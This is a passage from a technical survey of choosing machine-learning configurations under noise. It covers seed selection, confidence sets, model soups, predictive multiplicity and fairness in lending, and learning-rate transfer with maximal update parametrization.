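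The network with 256 units has only the third-highest mean, but the next smaller and next larger networks did well, so the curve lies above that mean at 256 units. Using the curve therefore means attributing part of the network's deficit to bad luck, which is reasonable if accuracy changes smoothly with size. If accuracy really dips at 256 units, the curve overestimates it there.

*Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) picks the tested configuration with the best posterior mean, then evaluates it again independently to get a fair estimate of its score. *Practical Batch Bayesian Optimization for Less Expensive Functions* (2018) recommends the best point anywhere on the surrogate, even if the search never tried it. Here that would be a network with about 313 units.

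A more cautious option is to subtract some of the surrogate's uncertainty from its prediction. This penalizes a lack of evidence, which more runs can fix, while subtracting the standard deviation of the scores penalizes variation that more runs can measure more precisely but not reduce. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) compared the cautious rule with the plain posterior mean. The two performed about equally well on ordinary test problems, but the cautious rule did much better at every budget on a problem with high noise and several isolated, misleading regions. That problem was designed to separate the rules, so the result shows when caution can help but not how often it does.

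*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) reports that for A/B tests, where the choice can have lasting effects, teams often prefer to pick the final configuration by hand rather than use the surrogate model's choice.

### A variance penalty tested on new domains

Penalizing variation seems especially attractive when a model will face a different kind of data than it was trained on. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, from November 2026, tested this with image classifiers trained on several domains, such as different camera locations, and used on a new one. The standard rule picked whichever of 64 configurations was most accurate on held-out images from all the training domains together. The new rule had two steps:

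1. Keep the 16 best configurations by the standard score.
2. For each of these, leave out one training domain at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out. Pick the configuration with the highest mean minus standard deviation across domains.

The study developed the rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others, with 14 target domains in total. The rule improved accuracy by an average of 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. Accuracy rose on five targets and fell on nine. All 14 of the rule's choices had a better mean-minus-deviation score on the training domains than the standard choice, but that advantage mostly did not carry over to the targets. Changes on individual targets ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3, and most effects changed sign with the training seed.

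The interval includes both a useful gain and a real loss, so the study doesn't establish that the two rules are equivalent. Its penalty applied to differences between domains rather than between seeds. A later variant that penalized both averaged 0.169 points below the standard rule, and the interval for that difference also included zero.

A selection rule can also overfit the datasets used to choose it. After the main test, the study compared the standard rule with nine alternatives on all four datasets, and none of the alternatives met its criteria for further testing. Choosing the best rule on three datasets and applying it to the fourth gave results that were, on average, 0.425 points worse than using the standard rule.

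### Reporting the configurations that remain tied

A researcher can report every configuration that the data can't rule out as the best, rather than a single winner. Hansen and colleagues call this a model confidence set. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes it as a set whose size depends on the data and which contains the best models with a chosen level of confidence.

A simple version for the example takes three steps:

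1. Compare each network size with each of the other four, using a paired one-sided t-test on the five shared seeds.
2. Remove a size if any of the four tests finds it worse at the 1.25% level, which is 5% divided by four.
3. Report the sizes that remain.

Each test has at most a 1.25% chance of wrongly removing the truly best size, so that size stays in the set with at least 95% probability. The tests remove 64 units because it is 6.7 standard errors worse than 512 units and the cutoff is 3.5. The other four sizes stay.

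*Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025) builds such sets from random searches and notes that this guarantee applies to each of the best models separately. A stronger guarantee, that the set contains all of them at once, may require including many poor models. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) shows how to construct confidence sets from cross-validation scores.

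The t-tests in the example account only for the noise from seeds, since all the runs used the same validation examples. McNemar's test compares two trained models using only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two models with about 90% accuracy disagree in this way on 120 of 2,000 examples. The test can distinguish them if their accuracies differ by more than about 1.1 points, but their separate 95% confidence intervals would overlap until the gap reached about 2.6 points. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses McNemar's test to count the alternatives that can't be distinguished from a selected model, and warns that overlapping intervals can hide real differences.

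Two configurations in the set may not be equally good. The 95% interval for the lead of 512 units over 1,024 units is −0.06 to 0.86 points, and the interval for its lead over 128 units is −0.15 to 0.35 points. Someone willing to lose up to half a point can therefore use 128 units fairly safely, but has too little evidence to accept 1,024.

Researchers should fix the tie-breaking rule before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise they can nearly always find a reason to prefer a favourite. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) takes all candidates within one standard error of the best, then chooses among them by most smoothing and then by fewest terms. Memory use, running time or ease of explanation could also break ties.

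If two goals conflict, there may be no single best configuration, even without noise. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) studied image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input. Because stronger guarantees usually lower ordinary accuracy, the paper reported the Pareto front, the configurations for which improving one goal worsens the other. One training method was generally better at high ordinary accuracy and another at strong guarantees. Comparing only one configuration per method could easily miss this difference.

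### Whether to select the seed

Researchers disagree about whether the seed should be part of the search. Bethard considers it safe to pick the seed with the best validation score, to combine models trained with different seeds, or to measure how sensitive a model is to the seed. Bethard considers it risky to use one fixed seed or to compare methods by varying only the seed. Of the 85 papers, 48 used seeds in one of these risky ways, while 12 selected a seed. The argument for selecting the seed is that leaving it untuned, like leaving the learning rate untuned, understates what a model can achieve.

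*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) disagrees, warning that tuning the seed can cause even stronger over-tuning. In one experiment, a search tuned the settings of a logic-problem solver on a single problem with a single seed. The search quickly found settings that worked extremely well with that seed, but the advantage did not carry over to new seeds.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between solvers and trained neural networks. A solver draws new random numbers every time someone uses it, so a lucky seed is worth little. A trained network keeps its weights, so if a seed led to a better network, the user continues to benefit. Choosing the network with the best validation score therefore helps only if that network really is better.

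When training is stable, picking the best-scoring of several runs mostly doesn't give a better model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The very best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

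Jordan's explanation is that different runs get different borderline images wrong, almost independently. If a fraction $\epsilon_i$ of runs misclassifies image $i$ and the test set has $n$ images, independent errors give accuracy a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i(1-\epsilon_i)}$$

This predicts 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. Most of the seed noise therefore came from the limited number of test images.

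For classifiers with two labels, Jordan derives that if the seeds are equally good and the runs are well calibrated as a group, the standard deviation of validation error across seeds is about $\sqrt{\tau/(2n)}$, where $\tau$ is the true error rate and $n$ is the number of validation examples. With 10% error and 1,000 examples, that is 0.71 points. If the measured standard deviation is no larger, there is little to gain from selecting a seed.

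When training is unstable, however, trying several seeds is a sensible way to avoid failed runs. Fregonara and colleagues note that BERT's developers did this for the smaller tasks. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that runs on MRPC and RTE often failed, scoring close to a model that always guesses the most common label. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

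*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measured the benefit of choosing among seeds for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Choosing the best of 100 seeds by validation loss lowered test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, but the median reduction was only 0.003. The choice of design mattered far more, with a gap of 0.039 between the best design and a simple one.

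### Shipping a model and judging a method

Much of the dispute is resolved once people say whether they want a model to use or a conclusion about a method. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) build this distinction into a procedure for language tasks with very few labelled examples. They choose the configuration with the best average score over several data splits. To judge a method, they then test the models from all the splits and report the mean and standard deviation. To get the best model for use, they retrain the chosen configuration on all the labelled data with several seeds.

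A company can therefore ship the 512-unit network that scored 90.8%, as long as it estimates that network's accuracy on new data. But a paper claiming that the method reaches 90.8% would be misleading, because the five runs averaged 90.3%.

Bethard is right that comparing methods by varying only the seed leaves out the other choices in a search. To compare the best possible models, Bethard proposes tuning the seed for both methods. That is fair only if both get the same number of seeds, and even then the method with noisier scores gains more from luck.

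### Retraining on all the data

Retraining the winning configuration on all the data usually helps, but it produces a model that nobody has validated. *Model validation in machine learning* says that retraining creates no new performance estimate. The outer results of nested cross-validation can be used in place of one. A separate test set can be used to check the retrained model itself, but only once. If the result leads to a change in the model, the test set has become development data.

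Retraining also undoes any selection of the seed, because reusing the winning seed doesn't reproduce the winning network. Summers and Dinneen found that training magnifies even tiny changes, so adding a fifth more training examples will almost certainly change the result as much as a new seed would.

This makes retraining risky for unstable models such as the larger BERT, because a failed run could go unnoticed. The researcher could hold out a small set of examples to catch failures, or keep the validated network and forgo training on the extra data. Ram (2023), in *Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation*, showed that retraining does not always reduce error on new data. A rule for deciding when to retrain did at least as well as always or never retraining, though only in tests on synthetic data.

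Early stopping also complicates retraining on all the data, because it normally uses validation data to decide when to end training. With no data held out, the number of steps has to come from the earlier runs. Partly for this reason, *Beyond IID* (2026) doesn't retrain its traditional models for tabular data. Instead, it averages the predictions of the models from all the cross-validation folds, whose training sets together cover every training example.

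### Averaging the finalists

Averaging the finalists' predictions avoids having to pick one model. If two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label, their log losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.7, which has a log loss of 0.36. The log loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the models' average log loss, so combining the finalists is on average at least as good as picking one at random, though it can be worse than using the best one.

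The main drawback of an ensemble is that every prediction requires running all its models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) avoided this by averaging the outputs of eight language models with 300 million parameters each, then training a single model of the same size to imitate them. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also found that a large ensemble did better when its members were trained with more passes through the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model. A search that scores models one at a time can therefore choose the wrong configuration for an ensemble.

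Averaging the networks' weights instead produces a single network that takes no longer to run than any one of them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) call the result a soup in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, with 72 random configurations. A uniform soup averages all 72 networks. A greedy soup starts with the network that has the best validation accuracy, tries adding the others from best to worst, and keeps each one that doesn't lower the soup's validation accuracy.

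| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets | Networks to run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38% | 47.83% | One |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% | One |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% | One |
| Averaged predictions | 81.19% | 50.77% | One per member |

The second-best network was 0.49 points behind the best on ImageNet but almost 4 points behind on the shifted test sets. The greedy soup beat both networks on both measures.

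Averaging weights works only if the networks are similar enough. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, merged every pair among 70 of these CLIP models using weighted averaging. Many merged networks did worse than the better member of the pair on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Merging helped when fine-tuning had changed the two networks in similar directions. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) averaged networks that didn't share a pretrained starting point, and accuracy fell as more networks were added, even with their weights aligned.

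Averaging runs that differ only in their randomness has had mixed results. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of language models, averaged three runs with different data orders, and the averaged model equalled or beat the best single run on all six data mixtures tested. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) averaged four seeds of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. The averaged model's accuracy was 0.3 points above the mean accuracy of the four seeds, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.3. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, and the averaged model still disagreed with each of them on about 6.5%.

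Developers also average checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, so that they don't have to pick one. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints and reports that the result was consistently stronger than any of them alone. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found only small gains in German from merging checkpoints and did not consider it a decisive source of capability.

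Averaging models still requires choosing which ones to include and how to weight them, and those choices can also overfit the validation data. A greedy soup cannot score below the best single network on the validation set used to build it, so its score there is not evidence that it is better. *Super Learner* (2026), a tutorial on combining models, therefore recommends nested cross-validation for reporting an ensemble's performance.

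## Checking whether equally accurate models treat people differently

Two models can each classify 900 of 1,000 people correctly and still disagree about 200 of them. This happens when each model misclassifies 100 people whom the other classifies correctly. If there are only two labels, one model is right and the other wrong in every disagreement, so two models that make the same 100 errors agree about everyone.

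A search that compares accuracies treats both cases as a tie. But in the second case, the tie-breaking rule or the random seed determines what happens to 200 people. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about equal overall performance give different predictions for the same individuals.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures. Both start from a baseline model $h_0$, usually the one somebody plans to deploy, and the set $S_\epsilon$ of competing models whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the baseline:

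$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)] \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a measure that needs no baseline. Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process, each trained on a different sample of the data, agree about a given person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict one label and $B_1$ the other, the estimate is

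$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when a large number of models split evenly.

In this invented example, five models decide on ten loan applicants whose later repayment is known:

| Applicant | Outcome | A | B | C | D | E | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | 1.0 |
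| 4 and 5 | Defaulted | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 1.0 |
| 6 | Repaid | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 1.0 |
| 7 | Repaid | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve | 0.4 |
| 8 | Defaulted | Reject | Reject | Approve | Reject | Reject | 0.6 |
| 9 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | Approve | 0.6 |
| 10 | Defaulted | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve | 0.6 |

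Each model makes the correct decision for eight of the ten applicants. With A as the baseline, switching to B changes no decisions and switching to C, D or E changes two, so discrepancy is 20%. Four applicants (7 to 10) get a different decision from the baseline's under at least one other model, so ambiguity is 40%. Average self-consistency is 0.82. Applicant 6 has perfect self-consistency even though every model gets the decision wrong, so agreement between models does not show that they are right.

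Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus $\epsilon$. More accurate models therefore have less room to disagree.

### How many people are affected

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about whether defendants or released prisoners would be rearrested or miss a court date. They used integer programming, an exact optimization method, to search every possible linear classifier. When they allowed one percentage point more error than the baseline, between 4% and 53% of people could get a conflicting prediction, depending on the dataset. On COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17% for predictions of any rearrest. The baseline was wrong about a third of the time, so models with similar error rates could make their mistakes on many different people.

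Ambiguity also differed between groups. For violent rearrest in COMPAS, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. In a rearrest task in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), it was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. In that study, its multiplicity measures also varied considerably with the performance score used to decide which models count as competing.

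Ambiguity is a worst-case measure because a person counts as ambiguous if even one of the good models gives them a different prediction. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that multiplicity may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can still make mostly the same predictions. It recommends sampling from the good models and estimating their average self-consistency.

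Cooper and colleagues measured typical disagreement rather than the worst case. For each dataset and type of model, they trained 101 models on bootstrap samples of the training data and compared the models' predictions for the same held-out people. They repeated this for ten train/test splits. With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly.

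Predictions were more consistent on Adult, an income-prediction dataset, where most people scored above 0.9. But they were more arbitrary for men than for women, while on COMPAS they were about equally arbitrary across racial groups.

These figures probably overstate the effect of changing only the seed. Each resampled training set leaves out about 37% of the original examples, and the researchers did not require the models to be equally accurate. Most studies examine only the model's output, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out. If a judge or loan officer makes the final decision, a different score may not change it.

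### What hyperparameters and seeds contribute

Marx and colleagues also ran something close to an ordinary hyperparameter search, training 1,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS that differed only in the type and strength of the penalty on large weights. Ambiguity among the competing models was 10% and discrepancy was 7%, well below the 44% and 17% for all linear classifiers. So comparing the trials of a search can reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out.

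Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, varied the hyperparameters of six types of model on 21 datasets. For each type, they found the configuration whose predictions differed most from the default's. On average, this configuration changed 4% of predictions for k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by the most similar training examples, and 62% for XGBoost.

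Those numbers include configurations that nobody would select. The search ranges were very wide, and XGBoost's disagreement came mainly from one penalty that went up to 1,024. When that penalty exceeded 1, disagreement rose and the performance score fell. Lower values therefore improved both consistency and performance, although Cavus and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two.

Configurations with the same score sometimes differed greatly in how many predictions they changed. The researchers picked datasets because the effect was visible in them, so we know it can happen but not how often.

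Seeds can also change how a model treats different groups. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained CheXNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays, 50 times with the same hyperparameters, changing only the order of the training images. For every abnormality they examined, AUROC differed by at most 0.023 between the best and worst seeds. But the difference between men and women in the share of true cases detected varied much more across seeds, by up to 0.226 for one abnormality.

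The small number of test cases may explain much of that variation. The study included abnormalities with more than 50 test examples per sex. Suppose there are 50 true cases per sex and a quarter of them are borderline, so each run has a 50% chance of detecting each one. If these detections are independent, the difference in detection rate between men and women has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. The expected range over 50 seeds is about 0.22, even if every seed is equally fair in the long run. Patients in the test set would still get different diagnoses from different seeds, but choosing the seed with the smallest gap would not make diagnoses fairer for new patients.

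### Searching for a fairer model or a fair-looking one

Being able to choose between equally accurate models can help reduce discrimination. Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a rejected loan applicant can begin by showing that approval rates differ between, say, men and women. The lender can answer that its model serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative that serves this need equally well with a smaller disparity.

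Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists because of multiplicity. They want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for one before deploying a model.

The same freedom makes it easy to find a model that only looks fair. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data with a method meant to reduce the difference in selection rates between men and women. Over ten data splits, the average difference was 20.1 points for logistic regression and between 9 and 11 for the other three. But on one split, logistic regression's difference was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only this split could present the least fair type of model as the fairest, perhaps without knowing it.

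*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes other choices that allow the same thing: adding or removing sensitive attributes, and trying different fairness measures until one gives a good result. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis as a safeguard.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether fairness gains survive on new data. They trained 10,000 models for each method by resampling the training data or changing the seed. They then drew up to 100 of these, picked the one with the smallest difference in selection rates on an evaluation set, and compared it on a separate test set with the average of the models drawn. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. Asterisks mark changes that went in the same direction in at least 95% of the repeats:

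| Dataset and model | What varied | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility, a measure of accuracy (points) | How often the pick was also the fairest on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Data sample | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | Data sample | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | Seed | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | Data sample | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
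| German Credit, decision tree | Data sample | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | Data sample | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest | Seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | Data sample | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

On Adult, the gains were real but mostly small, and changing only the seed reduced disparity least. German Credit is a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity. There, the search found the fairest of 100 models about 1% of the time, the same rate as picking at random. A search for a fairer model probably needs larger changes than a new seed. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different model families as well as different versions within a family.

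A gain that holds on new data from the same source can still disappear elsewhere. In a second experiment in *D-Hacking*, logistic regression's difference in selection rates was 8.7 points in the part of Boston where it was trained and 30.6 points in another part. *Balancing Act* (2023) found a similar problem with pruning, which shrinks a network by removing weights. The paper's method for limiting unequal harm to different groups worked on the training data but much less well on unseen data.

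These results also matter in court. Laufer and colleagues show that a less discriminatory model can't be defined by its measured scores alone. A rule could return memorized correct answers for one dataset and approve everyone in another. It would have perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it. The researchers conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, and the test accounts for limited data.

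Laufer and colleagues also warn against punishing companies for rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer. An honest seed search on the Adult dataset rejected such a model 70% of the time.

Reducing group disparities doesn't determine which individuals get a favourable decision. When Marx and colleagues broke ties between models on COMPAS by the difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, 102 models remained within one point of the best on both criteria. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research by Long and colleagues showing that group fairness requirements can make individual predictions more arbitrary.

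Looking at many models can also change the conclusion about groups. Cooper and colleagues found that on COMPAS, single logistic regressions wrongly predicted reoffending for an average of 14.7% of non-white and 12.6% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The difference of 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8, is much smaller than many published figures. They found near-equality between groups on almost every benchmark they tried, and suggest that earlier studies often reported differences that arose by chance in a few models. These results cover only differences in error rates on those benchmarks, so they don't justify skipping the check on a new model.

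### Whether arbitrary selection wrongs anyone

Suppose two configurations are equally accurate, but one would approve an applicant and the other would reject them, and the lender picks the one that rejects them for no particular reason. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this does not by itself wrong the applicant. A lender with a poor selection method mostly harms its own business, and it has no duty to applicants to run that business well. It does have other duties, such as keeping promises about its criteria and not discriminating by race.

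In their view, the moral problem arises when many lenders or employers use the same system. Anyone it misjudges is then shut out of a whole sector, a harm serious enough to need justification. An arbitrary criterion can't justify it, because it doesn't even serve the company's own aims. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) makes the related argument that shared algorithms create bottlenecks, where one unfavourable judgment blocks many opportunities at once.

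Applicant 7 in the table shows the difference. Two of the five models reject this person. If three lenders all use one model, picked at random from the five, there is a 40% chance that all three say no. If each lender picks its own model independently, the chance is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. The expected number of approvals is 1.8 either way, so separate models don't make a single rejection less likely, but they make complete exclusion much rarer. (Real lenders' models often share training data, so their errors would be less independent than this.)

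Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, if two employers each hire one of three candidates in turn, and all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third in both cases. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by the first employer may be hired by the second, since the second chooses from those who remain.

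This reply is strong for jobs but weaker for loans. A lender can approve everyone above a certain score, so the number of loans is not fixed in advance. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when score thresholds are fixed, using different algorithms leaves fewer people without a job or loan, but in hiring, fixed thresholds amount to assuming extra jobs.

They also question whether fairness requires giving everyone a chance. Lotteries are most plausible when people have equal claims, and some job candidates are better qualified than others. But if two equally accurate models rank two candidates in opposite orders, the models give no clear evidence about who has the stronger claim. A lottery between those two seems easier to defend than one among all applicants.

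Others object even to a single arbitrary decision. Cooper and colleagues consider effectively random classifications intuitively unfair and think such classifications raise questions of legitimacy and due process. That concern is strongest in criminal justice, where the state has to justify its decisions. Creel and Hellman write about fields such as hiring and lending, where no law or rule sets the criteria, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

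### Remedies and their costs

A system can abstain when its models disagree too much. Cooper and colleagues required a self-consistency of at least 0.75, so at least 87 of 101 models had to agree. On Adult, a single random forest had an error rate of 17%. The abstaining system's error rate was 8% for the people it classified and would have been close to 40% for the rest. But on COMPAS, the same rule would leave almost half the people without a prediction. Someone else then has to decide about them, which takes time and may be no less arbitrary. The system can also abstain more often for one group, as it did for men on Adult.

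Checking for agreement among averaged models instead of single ones reduced the number of abstentions. The error rate on Adult rose to 14%, still below that of a single model.

A majority vote gives everyone a prediction. In the loan example, it is right about nine of the ten applicants, one more than any single model. But it approves applicant 7 by three votes to two, so retraining one model with a new seed could reverse the decision. If every lender used the same ensemble, they would also all make its remaining errors. Hedden and Raghavan note that combining all the different algorithms into one could be at least as accurate as using them separately, but doubt that this is practical.

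Creel and Hellman prefer to pick a model at random from a set of good ones for each decision, because this spreads the errors over different people. In the loan example, random picks are right 80% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the majority vote. Applicant 7 would have a 60% chance of approval at each lender, but applicant 6 would gain nothing, since all five models reject that person. Someone who applies twice to the same lender could also get two different answers, which may be hard to explain. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) favors controlled variation where uniform decisions across a sector are a greater concern than arbitrary individual decisions.

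Marx and colleagues recommend reporting ambiguity and discrepancy the same way as test error, and letting the people affected contest their predictions. They also suggest giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one. In the loan example, this would approve applicants 7 to 10, two of whom defaulted, and accuracy would fall to 70%.

Their exact measurements took up to 18 hours of computing per dataset and work only for linear classifiers. A faster method is to save the validation predictions of every configuration that scored close to the best in the search, then count how many people get conflicting predictions. This takes almost no extra computing but gives only a lower bound on ambiguity. For group fairness, *D-Hacking* recommends that developers register their tests in advance and document every analysis they run, so that others can see how many models they tried before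 finding one that looked fair.

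## Tuning models too large to search at full size

A large language model can take weeks or months to train, so its developers can usually train it only once at full size. They can't retrain the finalists or repeat the search at that size. Instead, they search on small models, called proxies, and use the hyperparameters they find to train the full-size target.

Copying the best settings directly often fails. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained transformers of three widths, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. With the usual setup, known as standard parametrization, the validation losses were:

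| Width | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.004 | Rate 0.016 | Rate 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** | 3.879 |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 | 3.383 |
| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 | 7.477 |

Each time the width grew by a factor of four, the best learning rate fell by about the same factor. The best rate for the narrowest model ruined training for the widest. (The widest model did best at the lowest rate in the grid, so an even lower one might have been better.)

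### Maximal update parametrization

Yang and Hu proposed maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for changing a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced μTransfer, a tuning method that applies μP to a small model and a large one, searches on the small model, and copies its best settings to the large one.

The rules follow from how sums grow with width. A unit in a hidden layer adds up $n$ products of a weight and an input, where $n$ is the width. At the start of training the weights are random, so many of the products cancel and the sum grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Starting weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ keep the sum the same size at any width.

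Training updates depend on the inputs, so the changes they make to the $n$ products tend to add up instead of cancelling. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so one step changes the unit's output by about $n$ times the learning rate. At 16 times the width, the same rate changes the output 16 times as much. Dividing the rate by $n$ removes this dependence on width.

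For Adam, the quantities scale with width as follows:

| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (word embeddings) | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | constant | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | constant | $1/n$ |

In transformers, μP also divides attention scores by the size $d$ of each attention head instead of by $\sqrt{d}$, again because the terms summed in each score become correlated during training. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not work as well, because the updates to the embeddings don't grow with width, and the embeddings in a wide model would barely learn.

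The developer tunes a base learning rate on the proxy. If the proxy has width 256 and the target 4,096, the target's hidden and output layers use a sixteenth of that rate, and its embeddings use the full rate. A given base rate should then change each layer's output by about the same amount at both widths, so the base rate that gives the lowest loss should also be about the same. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) confirms this for linear networks, where the best rate approaches a nonzero constant under μP as width grows but shifts towards zero under standard parametrization.

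*Tensor Programs V* also measured search noise by repeating whole searches 25 times on a translation task. The same computing budget covered either five trials on the full-size model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median translation score was 35.00 for the full-size searches and 35.33 for μTransfer, which copies settings from the small model using μP. The gap was larger for unlucky searches, with 25th-percentile scores of 33.62 for full-size search and 35.27 for μTransfer. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

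In the largest experiment, settings found on a proxy with 40 million parameters were used to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining. The validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. Some of that gain may not come from tuning, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and the μTransfer model used higher numerical precision.

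### Where transfer fails

μP does not cover settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, because their best values also depend on the amount of data. *Tensor Programs V* warns that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

Transfer across depth is less reliable than across width. In the same experiments, it worked only for transformers that rescale values before each layer, and even then the best spread of starting weights changed with depth. *u-μP* (2024), which modifies the rules, found that the best learning rate stayed constant across widths, drifted slightly with batch size and training length, and drifted more with depth. It therefore recommends proxy models that differ from the target mainly in being narrower. It also found that the best learning rate for the embeddings transferred poorly under the original rules.

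Lingle tested more than a dozen variations on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. In most of them, the best base learning rate was the same at all three widths, but neighbouring rates in the grid differed by a factor of four, so the tests could not detect smaller shifts. Transfer failed when the network had trainable scaling factors in its normalization layers. It also failed from the smallest model with the Lion optimizer, but worked when that model's results were averaged over three seeds, so the failure may have been due to seed noise.

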